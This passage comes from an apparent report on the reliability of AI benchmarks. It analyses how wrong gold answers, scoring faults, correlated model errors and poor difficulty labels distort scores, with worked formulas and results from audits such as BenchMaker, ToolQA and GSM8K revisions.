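In the first four rows, the physicists checked only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had scored zero. Those counts of faulty questions are therefore minimums, because a question the model "passed" can also have a wrong gold answer. In the last two rows, they audited every question listed. They found faults in 60% of CMT-Benchmark, which specialists in condensed matter physics had written, and could repair all but one of the faulty questions. Many of the problems were missing assumptions like the one about the energy formula, so a less strict auditor would report lower rates.

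A partial audit of *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test by experts at several institutions, also gives only a minimum. Reviewers checked the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly, and withheld 21 of the 40 from scoring. That is 5.5% of the test's 380 questions, but the audit did not cover the other 340. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found wrong gold answers in 238 of 998 cybersecurity questions (23.8%), but an automatic filter had picked those questions because models disagreed with the gold answer, so the rate for the benchmarks as a whole could be far lower.

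Model-written items don't look clearly worse than human-written ones in these audits. The comparison is loose, though, because it sets reading questions and short factual items against research-level physics. Gill and colleagues made a closer comparison by asking 16 language-technology researchers to judge human and GPT-4 Turbo versions of the same kind of material. For small edits to passages and questions, the researchers generally thought the model's versions followed the guidelines better. Gill and colleagues attribute this to the edits' apparent simplicity, so the model may have followed the guidelines better by writing easier items.

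### What faulty items do to a score

Let e be the share of items with a wrong gold answer, and let a be the solver's true accuracy. Let m be the probability that, on one of the faulty items, the solver gives the same wrong answer as the gold. The solver scores a on the sound items and m on the faulty ones, so:

observed score = (1 − e)a + em

With e = 0.10, a = 0.90 and m = 0, the observed score is 0.81. Even a perfect solver would get only 0.90.

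The value of m depends on the defect. If an item has two defensible answers and the solver picks between them at random, m is about 0.5, and the score in this example rises to 0.86. If the solver tends to make the same mistakes as the writer model, m could be as high as 0.90. The observed score would then also be 0.90, and nobody could tell from it that a tenth of the gold answers were wrong.

The formula assumes that a is the same on both groups of items. This may not hold, because a writer model is more likely to get the answer wrong when the question is hard. Without the assumption, the observed score equals the true accuracy on all items plus e(m − f), where f is the solver's true accuracy on the faulty items. Suppose a solver is right on 90% of all items but on only half of the faulty ones. With e = 0.10 and m = 0, it scores 0.85, a loss of 5 points rather than the 9 that the formula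 predicts.

The physics audit allows a rough check of the formula. After the auditors removed the 86 faulty questions from HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 78.7% on the remaining 116. With e = 86/202 and m = 0, the formula gives a score of 45.2% on the full set, close to the measured 47.3%. This match is only weak support for the formula, because the auditors searched for faults only among questions the model had failed, which keeps m close to zero.

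Scoring faults can distort results more than wrong gold answers do. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from 26.5% to 90.2% after the auditors removed 13 faulty questions and replaced the scorer. By the formula, 13 faulty questions in 100 would lower 90.2% only to 78.5%, so most of the remaining gap must come from the scorer.

Errors can also change how models rank. On a test with e = 0.10, two solvers with true accuracies of 0.98 and 0.92 would score 0.882 and 0.888 if the better one never matched a wrong gold answer and the other matched 60% of them. A real reversal of this kind happened on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom in the Stanford comparison to second from the top after the revision.

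### How confident can we be in a ranking?

Yuan and colleagues give a formula for the chance that the model with the higher score really is better when some items are faulty. Let ā and b̄ be the observed scores of models A and B on N items, with A ahead. Let K be the share of faulty items, and assume that both models have the same success rate on them. Each model's accuracy on the sound items then follows from its observed score, and the gap between the two models is (ā − b̄)/(1 − K). Dividing this gap by its standard error gives:

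z = (ā − b̄)√N / √(ā(1 − ā) + b̄(1 − b̄))

The probability that A is better is then Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Yuan and colleagues give 1 − Φ(z), but that is less than one half whenever A has the higher score, so they presumably meant Φ(z).

For scores of 0.81 and 0.78 on 500 items, z is about 1.18 and the probability is about 88%. The printed version of the formula would give 12%. The formula treats the two scores as independent, although both models answer the same items, so comparing them item by item would usually be more precise.

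K doesn't appear in the formula because it enlarges the estimated gap and its standard error by the same factor. Yuan and colleagues conclude that faulty items don't affect the significance of a ranking, as long as the faults favour neither model. This holds for a given pair of observed scores, but faulty items also change the scores. If a tenth of the items are faulty and neither model ever matches a wrong gold answer, observed scores of 0.81 and 0.78 correspond to true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.867. On 500 sound items, those accuracies would give a probability of about 95% that the ranking is correct. A developer would need about 980 items to reach the same confidence with the faulty test.

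The assumption that A and B succeed equally often on faulty items matters more. If A matches wrong gold answers 30 percentage points more often than B, as might happen if A had written the test, A's whole 3-point lead could come from faulty items making up just a tenth of the test. Adding more items of the same kind would then only increase the confidence the formula assigns to a lead that doesn't exist.

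## Which checks catch wrong or ambiguous answers?

A check can expose a wrong gold answer only if the checker reaches a different one. Suppose the Bergen item comes with daily totals from one station, and the writer model missed a day with 20.4 mm. A checker that also misses this day will confirm the wrong answer. Ambiguity is even easier to miss, because a checker that makes the same unstated assumption as the writer, such as that days run from midnight to midnight, will get the same answer. A good checker therefore needs to be accurate, and any mistakes it does make need to differ from the writer's.

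The table lists the common checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | On the Bergen item | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The writer rereads its item | The model looks over the question and its answer of 4 | A miscount it overlooks again |
| Repeated solving | The model counts the days ten times, and a program takes the most common answer | A miscount it makes most of the time |
| Other models solve it blind | Different models count the days without seeing the 4 | A miscount or assumption they share with the writer |
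| A judge model | A model reads the question, the answer and the reasoning, then rates them | Wrong reasoning that looks convincing |
| A program computes the answer | Code counts the days in the table | Mistakes in the code or data, and unclear wording |
| A human expert | A hydrologist reviews the item | Slips, and anything outside the expert's specialty |

### Rereading and repeated solving

BenchMaker gained little from having the model that wrote the items reread them once they were finished. Starting a new conversation, which hides the model's earlier reasoning from it, may not help much either. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had models look for them. On a scale where 100% means no missed errors and no false alarms, Claude scored 27.1% in the original conversation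 and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance.

Two reviews by Claude in new conversations found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But that pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude. The study is small, and Song could not verify all of Claude's records. Because the errors were planted, the results don't show how often a model overlooks its own errors.

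In repeated solving, the model answers the question from scratch several times. This works well against random slips. If the model counts the days correctly 80% of the time, at least six of ten answers will be correct about 97% of the time. But if it makes the same miscount 80% of the time, the majority will be wrong just as often.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much repeated calls add. Seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged ten times whether each answer to a reasoning question was correct. On the main set of questions, the ten judgments contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, according to this formula:

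effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of judgments and ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same item. With ρ = 0.8, ten judgments are equivalent to 1.22 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to 1.23. More repeats can never raise this above 1/ρ, or 1.25.

Voting can even make checking worse. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a study of how well models check mathematical solutions, voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score on one measure from 76.3% to 32.0%. The study attributes the drop to extra samples, which can make a wrong judgment more stable.

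BenchMaker uses the vote only to find disputes. When the most common answer differs from the gold answer, the model receives the question again with the reasoning for both answers and instructions to assess the question, go through each line of reasoning step by step, and not favour the longer one. The model then chooses an answer, or replies that no option is correct or that several are.

Yuan and colleagues chose this method because earlier research found that models judge more accurately when they compare two answers than when they rate one. The Bergen item shows why that might be. If one line of reasoning lists four wet days and the other five, the model only has to look up the extra day in the table.

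### Other models solving blind

Labels can be checked with a model from a different family, which may not share the writer's habits. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sending messages to the right department, used this check on labels from one model family. Gemma 4 31B, from another family, labelled all 322 test messages without seeing the gold labels and agreed with 313 of them (97.2%). Agreement was above 99% for "billing" and "technical" but 92.0% for "other". Some of the disputed messages may have no single right label. For example, a message about a payment problem caused by an outage could reasonably go to either billing or technical support.

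The two models could agree on a wrong label, so the 97.2% is not the share of labels that are correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They collected multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Counting all questions would have been misleading, since two good models agree on most questions by being right.

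| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Expected agreement from random wrong choices | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

The expected figure is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.

After accounting for accuracy and other factors, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. Their equation predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A stronger checker therefore makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are more likely to match those of a strong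 model that wrote the questions.

Faulty questions may explain part of this. Both leaderboards use questions from MMLU, some of which have wrong gold answers. If two models give the correct answer to such a question, the leaderboard counts them as making the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes.

Newer models also share many errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best judge model did better than a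 panel of nine, whose votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested even newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each judge is wrong on 8% of items, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64% of them. At 7.7 times that rate, two of these judges would both be wrong on about 4.9% of items, so when one is wrong, the other would also be wrong about 62% of the time.

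These three models come from different companies, so using several companies' models doesn't guarantee independent checks. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same error correlation between strong models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a fairly small difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families on a mix of easier tests.

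Weaker models make more varied mistakes, but also more mistakes overall. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five small open ones. This panel was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, compared with 1.41 for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5% against 93.3%).

All 67 models in Chen's largest test failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the gold answers to these problems. This is about 2.5 times the number of shared failures predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Some of these gold answers may be wrong, however, since a problem that every model fails may be either very hard or faulty.

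### What a filter keeps and discards

Many developers delete any item on which a checker disagrees with the gold answer. Suppose 15% of the gold answers in a four-option test are wrong, and a checker that can't see the gold answers agrees with 90% of the correct ones. Then 76.5% of the original items (0.85 × 0.90) have correct gold answers and pass the filter.

The number of wrong gold answers that survive the check depends on how often the checker repeats the writer's error. If their errors are independent, the checker is wrong 10% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, then it picks the writer's wrong option about 3.3% of the time. If 15% of gold answers are wrong, about 0.5% of all items (0.15 × 0.033) survive with a wrong gold answer.

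| Chance that the checker repeats a wrong gold answer | Items kept with a right answer | Items kept with a wrong answer | Share of kept items that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (independent errors) | 76.5% | 0.5% | 0.65% |
| 6% | 76.5% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 76.5% | 9.0% | 10.5% |

The 60% in the last row is the share of the writer's faulty items on which the checker repeats the writer's error. The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured on Helm is how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. If the checker were wrong on 10% of the writer's faulty items and chose the writer's option in 60% of those cases, it would repeat the writer's error on 6% of the faulty items, as in the middle row. To reach 60%, the checker must also tend to fail on the questions that the writer fails on.

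The 62% calculated for the newest judges suggests that this can happen. But those judges had only two options, so any two that were both wrong automatically agreed. With four options the figure would probably be lower, and the share of wrong answers after filtering would then be between the last two rows.

In all three cases, the filter also discards items whose gold answers are correct, and these amount to 8.5% of all items. If the checker repeats 60% of the writer's errors, these correct items make up more than half of everything the filter discards (8.5 of 14.5 percentage points). They are probably harder than average, because the checker got them wrong, so discarding them probably lowers the share of hard items. For example, if half of the items with correct gold answers are easy and half are hard, and the checker solves 98% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones, the share of hard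 items among them falls from 50% to about 46%.

BenchMaker's mathematics test became easier as Yuan and colleagues added checks. The failure rate on its hardest fifth fell from 62.8% to 51.5%. They suggest that wrong gold answers had made the earlier items look harder than they were. But BenchMaker also starts an item over when the model flags a possible mistake, so it may have discarded some sound but difficult questions. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the failure rates alone.

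The cybersecurity audit in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* found that the gold answer was wrong in 238 disputed questions and right in 653. Deleting every disputed question would therefore have removed almost three right answers for each wrong one. An automated system with web search made these judgments, so some may be wrong, but they suggest that it is better to review disputed questions than to delete them.

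### Judge models

A judge model sees the question with its gold answer, and often the writer's reasoning, so it can flag a question as ambiguous or missing information, whereas a blind solver normally just returns an answer. But the judge may accept a wrong answer because the reasoning looks plausible. To rate soundness, BenchMaker prompts the judge to go through the reasoning step by step without solving the problem independently, and then to test the answer by putting it back into the problem.

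Judging is much harder without a trusted answer for comparison. When Zhang and Martinez withheld the reference answers from their seven judges, all seven accepted wrong answers to the harder set of questions at least as often as right ones. A judge that checks gold answers is in the same position, because it has no other answer key. The seven judges were fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off where possible, so a stronger judge should do better.

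A judge's ratings can also depend on how much it writes. Yuan and colleagues tested this with MATH, a set of competition problems written by people. They assumed that all the problems were sound, so a perfect judge would rate them all the same. Their judge, Qwen-Plus, rated harder problems lower. Harder problems tended to be longer, and the judge wrote longer analyses of them, which gave it more chances to find a fault that wasn't there.

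Longer analyses had the opposite effect when the judge rated how well a question matched the requested topic. Yuan and colleagues think this is because a long analysis is likely to contain more words related to the topic. After they accounted for analysis length, neither the question's difficulty nor its length had a significant effect on either rating. The pattern was the same when GPT-4o mini was the judge.

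They correct for this when they compare generators, using a regression:

average rating = generator's own score + b × length of the judge's analysis + error

The number b is the change in rating for each extra unit of length. Suppose ratings fall by 0.01 for every 50 extra words. A generator whose items lead to analyses 200 words longer than another's would get 0.04 added back.

This correction could hide real faults. If none of the options in an item is correct, a judge may write a long analysis because it keeps rechecking its work. The correction would then treat part of a deserved low rating as bias. The test on MATH can't show how often this happens, because it assumed that MATH had no faulty items.

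A judge can estimate the number of faulty items fairly well without finding the right ones. When people checked the sample of 80 BenchMaker items by hand, they found six faulty ones. The judge flagged five, but only three of those were among the six. Its count may help a developer decide whether a test needs more work, but deleting the items it flagged would have left three of the six faulty items in the test.

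Judges also tend to accept mistakes they would make themselves. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This method overrated models that were less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same developer. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the key was wrong. A weak judge could similarly reject a correct gold answer written by a stronger model.

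### Answers computed by program

In ToolQA, a program computes most of the gold answers, so no model has to write them. Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT draft about 50 question templates for each data source, such as a table of flights. People then removed templates that ChatGPT could answer from memory more than half the time and ones that asked for information the data didn't contain. For example, they removed a question about the average price of a flight because the table had no prices.

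This left 117 templates. The question in one is whether the flight from one airport to another on a given date was cancelled or diverted. A program fills in the airports and date from the table, and code written for that template loads the data, finds the matching row and reads off the answer. For the Bergen item, the same approach would count the days above 20 mm directly from the daily totals, so the count would include the day with 20.4 mm.

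A mistake in the code can affect many questions at once. All 100 of ToolQA's easy questions about scientific papers come from one template, so one coding mistake could spoil an eighth of the benchmark's 800 easy questions. But checking one template by hand is much quicker than checking 100 separate answers.

Code also can't make an unclear question clear. The flight template doesn't include a flight number, and an airline may fly a route several times a day. If it cancels the morning flight but not the evening one, both "yes" and "no" are defensible. Similarly, a program can count the wet days at one station in Bergen, but the solver still needs to know which station the question means.

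Another 100 easy questions are school mathematics problems from GSM8K and have no templates. Zhuang and colleagues chose problems that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. This method is more likely to select problems with wrong gold answers, because correct answers to them look like mistakes.

Computed answers are less reliable when a model writes the code. In *X-Coder* (2026), which produces programming tasks, the model R1-0528 wrote several programs for each task, and the most common output became the expected answer. With eight programs per task, this method had a false-positive rate of 5.27% when compared with verified data. Running the programs avoids arithmetic errors, but most of them may still be based on the same misreading of the task.

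### Response statistics and human experts

Experts can judge both the answer and the wording, but having them review every item in a large test is too expensive. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use the results of many models to decide which items experts should review first. They assume that a model's total score summarizes its ability well. Models that do well on the rest of the test should then be more likely to pass any given item, so an item that they fail more often than weaker models do is suspicious.

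Suppose six models score 90%, 85%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 40% on the other questions. The three best correctly answer 5 to the Bergen item, while the three weakest miscount as the writer did and answer 4. The gold answer is 4, so only the three weakest get credit, and the correlation between passing this item and the score on the rest of the test is about −0.94.

In one example from AIR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, a prompt in slang asks for a character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. The test was meant to detect negative stereotypes about people, but models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds did better.

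Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks and had reviewers, mostly subject specialists, examine the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) had evident faults. On GSM8K, the reviewer also found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. The 84% applies only to the most suspicious items, so it isn't an error rate for a whole benchmark. It also includes scoring faults, which are so common in GSM8K that even a random sample of its questions would have contained many.

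For this method, Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, or roughly 30,000 to 40,000 answers for a new test of 500 items. Different statistics flagged different questions in GSM8K, and none found all the known faults. An item that every model passes or every model fails has no correlation with anything, so the method can't detect a wrong gold answer that all the models share. It may also flag a sound item if the test covers several unrelated skills, because a model can be good at one and bad at another.

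A language model can review the items before people do. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, with their gold answers and several solvers' responses, and asked it to classify any faults and explain them briefly. They report that 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid. But only about 30 questions were invalid, and no whole number of correct flags would give exactly that percentage, so the figure may be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. Most of the faults were scoring errors, which a model can often spot by comparing a response with the gold answer. The result is weak evidence about harder subjects, where the judge may not know the correct answer.

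Human reviewers can find the cause of an error that models and statistics may not explain. One question in ThaiExam, a set of Thai school and professional exam questions, asks how many nouns a passage contains. The correct answer, seven, is not among the options. A native speaker realised that software had probably misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three when it extracted the text from an image.

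Experts miss faults too. In the Colombian law benchmark, a legal assistant, a specialist and then a committee reviewed every question. They edited 93% of the questions they kept, but in most areas of law only one specialist checked each question. Manrique and colleagues later looked at the ten multiple-choice questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, all of which had passed the review. Two required a document that the solvers didn't have, one was ambiguous, one depended on a contested legal doctrine, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

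## Are the items labelled hard the ones that models fail?

The Bergen item is labelled "hard" only because the prompt asked for a hard question. A developer could instead show the finished question to a model and ask how hard it looks, or measure its difficulty by having a dozen solvers try it. The requested level, the model's rating and the measured difficulty can differ completely.

Measured difficulty also depends on how many times each solver attempts an item. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes a model's expected success rate over repeated attempts from its result on a single attempt. If a solver counts the wet days in Bergen correctly seven times in ten, a single attempt has a 30% chance of making the item look too hard for it. Using several attempts per solver, or many solvers, reduces this noise.

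### A rank correlation by hand

Suppose a developer requests six items at difficulty levels 1 to 6, gives them to a group of solvers, and ranks the items by how many solvers failed them, from fewest (1) to most (6).

| Requested level | Rank by failure rate | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
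| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 34. With n items and no ties, Spearman's formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Here the correlation is 1 − 204/210, or about 0.03, so the requested levels are almost unrelated to which items the solvers fail. Six items are far too few to prove this, though, because the correlation between two unrelated orderings varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.45 for six items and 0.045 for 500.

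### BenchMaker's results

Yuan and colleagues made the same comparison for language-understanding items written by GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. They checked the failure rates of their twelve solvers against the requested difficulty levels, GPT-4o mini's own difficulty ratings, and β, the share of GPT-4o mini's repeated answers that differ from the gold answer.

| Label | Rank correlation with measured difficulty | Share of the "hardest" fifth that really belongs there |
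|---|---|---|
| Requested level | 0.021 | about 21% |
| Model's own rating | 0.089 | about 24% |
| β, from repeated answers | 0.415 | about 40% |

The last column uses each correlation to estimate how many of the items labelled as the hardest fifth are also in the hardest fifth by measured difficulty, assuming that both the label and the measured difficulty follow a bell curve. Picking items at random would give 20%, so a developer who selects the "hardest" items by requested level does hardly better than chance. Even when items are selected by β, most of them are not in the hardest fifth by measured difficulty.

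Requested levels worked slightly better for mathematics (0.109) and common sense (0.047), and the model's own ratings looked promising only for mathematics. Yuan and colleagues suggest that β does better because the model has to reason through the question, and because a missed answer is an objective fact. A model that only rereads a question may judge its difficulty by length or vocabulary.

In the mathematics test, Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by replacing the requested level with β and leaving the items unchanged. The correlation rose from 0.175 to 0.403. Adding checks on the gold answers had already raised the correlation for the requested level from 0.115 to 0.175, probably because models often fail an item with a wrong gold answer, whatever level the prompt requested.

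The complete pipeline, which also uses earlier hard items as examples, did about as well or slightly better.

| Subject | BenchMaker | Human-written benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.434 | 0.143 (MATH) |
| Language understanding | 0.477 | 0.000 (MMLU-Pro) |
| Common sense | 0.439 | 0.000 (HellaSwag) |

MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag have no difficulty levels, so their zeros don't show that people are bad at labelling. Only MATH allows a real comparison, and that comparison somewhat favours BenchMaker. MATH's levels were meant for people solving open-ended problems, but Yuan and colleagues turned the problems into multiple-choice questions, with wrong options taken mostly from models' mistakes. Answer options can change how hard a problem is. When Yuan and colleagues removed the options from BenchMaker's own mathematics items, the failure rate on the hardest fifth rose from 76.8% to 86.5%.

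Using a larger writer didn't help. On mathematics, the correlation was 0.432 for GPT-4o and 0.401 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three writers date from 2024 and most of the solvers were small, so these correlations may not hold for current models. β should become less useful as writers improve, because a model that answers nearly all its own questions correctly gives nearly all of them a β of zero.

### Do newer models judge difficulty better?

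*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, had each model rate the difficulty of every task from 1.0 to 10.0 without solving it. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the other tasks barely tracked their success on them. A developer could use such ratings to find a few very hard items, but not to reliably separate easy items from medium ones.

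Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) tested in *CyberCertBench* whether GPT-5 could sort cybersecurity questions by difficulty. Most of the questions came from professional certification exams. They ranked the questions by how many models answered them correctly and split them into equal groups of hard, medium and easy. GPT-5 described what distinguished the groups, then used its descriptions to sort questions it hadn't seen. Random guessing would have scored 33.3% on their measure, which combines missed and mistaken assignments. GPT-5 averaged 36.7% when it wrote the descriptions without knowing the measured difficulties, and 39.0% when it combined several descriptions based on labelled examples.

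The results varied widely between question sets. The best average was 48.9%, on a set of only 43 questions, most of which were used as examples. On one older benchmark, GPT-5 did worse than chance, which Keppler and colleagues attribute to the benchmark having too few hard questions. The tests suggest that rereading a question is still a poor way to predict whether models will fail it. They don't directly show how well a 2026 model can write questions at a requested difficulty, because people wrote most of the questions tested.

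Some indirect evidence suggests that requested difficulty levels can be useful. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write follow-up questions and tested whether feedback based on a solver's answers improved its accuracy on the original medical questions. For GLM4-Flash, the weakest solver, accuracy rose by 12.7 percentage points when the requested level changed with the solver's performance and by 9.6 when it stayed fixed. For GPT-4.1 as the solver, the gains were 7.5 and 7.0 points. Changing the level therefore had some effect, but the "hard" questions may have differed in topic or style without being harder.

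### Wrong gold answers that look like hard items

β and measured difficulty both count misses against the stored gold answer, so a wrong gold answer can raise both. The label then matches the measured difficulty, although the question may be easy.

Faulty items can create a correlation by themselves. Let e be the share of faulty items, and suppose they rank above all the others on both measures. If the two measures are unrelated among the sound items, the rank correlation is still:

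ρ = 3e(1 − e)

For e = 0.075, the error rate in the hand check of 80 BenchMaker items, this gives 0.21, about half of β's 0.415. This is an extreme case, since real faulty items would not all rank at the top. Faults probably don't explain most of β's correlation, because the 0.403 on mathematics was measured after the checks had raised the items' soundness score to that of the human-written test.

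If the writer repeats its mistake every time, however, β is zero and the item looks easy, even though more careful solvers fail it.

Faulty items probably do the most damage in the hardest subset. If 7.5% of a test's items are faulty and all of them are in the hardest fifth, they make up 37.5% of that fifth. If solvers fail 50% of the sound items in that subset and 95% of the faulty ones, the observed failure rate is about 67%, so the subset looks much harder than it is. The hand check can't rule this out, since a random sample of 80 contains only about 16 items from the hardest fifth.

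One remedy is to check that an item is valid before counting failures on it. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when writing reading puzzles, such as finding the sentence that doesn't belong in a passage. One model writes an easy puzzle, and another checks that it is clear, coherent and answerable. A third model then tries to solve it. The puzzle enters the benchmark if that model fails; otherwise, the first model writes a harder version, which must pass the same checks.

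This order stops puzzles that the checker recognised as faulty from counting as hard, but the checker has to be good. In the main experiment, models from the same family filled all three roles for each set of puzzles, so they may have made the same mistakes. The scores give some reason for concern. Averaged over four sets of puzzles, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 54.2%, GPT-4o 56.0% and o4-mini, a later model trained to reason, 57.1%. If the puzzles were hard because they required careful reasoning, o4-mini should have led by more. The scores would be this close if the puzzles had two defensible answers, but also if they needed a skill in which these models hardly differ.

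A single failure is also weak evidence of difficulty. If a solver has an 80% chance of solving each version and tries five versions, it will fail at least one of them 67% of the time. Repeating the attempt before accepting a puzzle would remove many of the puzzles that the solver failed only by chance.

Truong and colleagues' method flags items that strong solvers fail and weaker ones pass, but the wrong answers are also informative. If strong solvers all give the same answer and it differs from the gold one, the gold answer may be wrong. Scattered answers suggest that the question is hard or unclear. Models share many mistakes, so a person still has to judge the items. Reviewing the hardest fifth first makes the best use of that person's time.

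### An expert's labels that did not predict failure

A human expert can also assign poor difficulty labels. In the Indian financial-regulation benchmark from *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, a specialist in these regulations wrote the questions and set their difficulty levels. The 160 easy items require a single fact from the passage, the 182 medium ones combine several clauses or need a calculation, and the 64 hard ones span several regulations or need complex arithmetic.

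Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard in three of the twelve models, close to the number expected by chance. If the labels were unrelated to accuracy, a model's three scores would still fall in that order one time in six, or in two of the twelve models on average.

Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the clearest decline, from 83.1% on easy items to 68.8% on hard ones. Part of this drop may come from the scoring program, which compared text with the gold answer and marked 76.1% of the model's answers correct overall, while a judge model accepted 94.8%. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher on hard items (90.6%) than on easy ones (79.4%). With only 64 hard items, its hard-item score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, but five other models also did better on the hard items.

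The study's explanation is that hard questions usually state each step explicitly, while a medium question may depend on one subtle clause. A long chain of clear steps can be easier for a model than a single phrase that it might misread. In addition, no label could sort 148 of the 406 items by difficulty for these models, because all twelve solved 143 of them and none solved the other five.

Question type predicted failure better than the difficulty label did. Average accuracy was 91.5% for spotting contradictions, 84.0% for interpreting rules, 77.8% for questions about dates and 67.2% for calculations, and the order was largely the same across models. Some of the gap again comes from scoring, because the scoring program often rejects correct numbers in an unexpected format. A solver could also get 85.5% of the contradiction questions right by always answering "no". Even so, a developer who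 wanted a harder subset would have done better to choose the calculation questions than the items labelled hard.

### Levels that did track failure

Other 2026 benchmarks have levels that predict failure much better. In *PROBE* (2026), a test of writing computer programs, most models solved between 39% and 77% of the level 0 tasks on the first attempt, but only about 2% to 20% of the level 3 tasks. These ranges don't overlap, so level 3 was harder for strong and weak models alike. Some of the extra failures came from code that didn't compile. For Qwen2.5 14B, the share of such errors rose from 13% to 39%.

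*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) used logic problems at set levels of complexity. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 13B fell below 30% accuracy at the harder levels, but the levels made little difference to Qwen3 14B, which stayed above 90% at every level. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, the labels for whether a task needs tools also matched the average failure rates of six models.

In these benchmarks, a higher difficulty level requires the solver to write a more complex algorithm, solve a more complex logic problem or manage without a tool it needs. By contrast, prompts that ask for "deep thinking" or a question fit for a professor leave the writer model to decide what makes the task harder. The tasks in these benchmarks were also hard enough for models to fail. Most solvers failed at least 23% of PROBE's easiest tasks, whereas more than a third of the financial questions were answered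 correctly by every model.

A difficulty label based on counting something in the task, as the financial expert counted reasoning steps, is useful only if solvers find the extra work difficult. A developer could add work to the Bergen item by asking for the count over ten years instead of one month, but this would make little difference to a solver that can run code. An unusual data format might be a greater obstacle for that solver. Only a trial with actual solvers can show which items are harder for them, and its results can then replace the labels.

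### Replacing labels with estimates

The simplest estimate of an item's difficulty is its average failure rate, but this can mislead when different solvers attempt different items. An item that half of a group of strong models fail is harder than one that half of a group of weak models fail. Item response theory takes the solvers' ability into account.

If every solver attempts every item equally often, the basic one-parameter model ranks items exactly as the average failure rate does. Its advantage then lies in placing items and solvers on a common scale, so that a developer can add an item later without testing everything again. Sun and colleagues do this by keeping the solvers' abilities fixed and choosing the difficulty b at which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number:

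sum of Kⱼ / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − b))) = sum of cⱼ

Here solver j has ability θⱼ and gives cⱼ correct answers in Kⱼ attempts. Suppose three solvers with abilities −1, 0 and 2 each try a new item ten times and give 11 correct answers in total. At difficulty b = 1, the expected numbers of correct answers are 1.2, 2.7 and 7.3, which add up to 11.2, so the item's difficulty is about 1.

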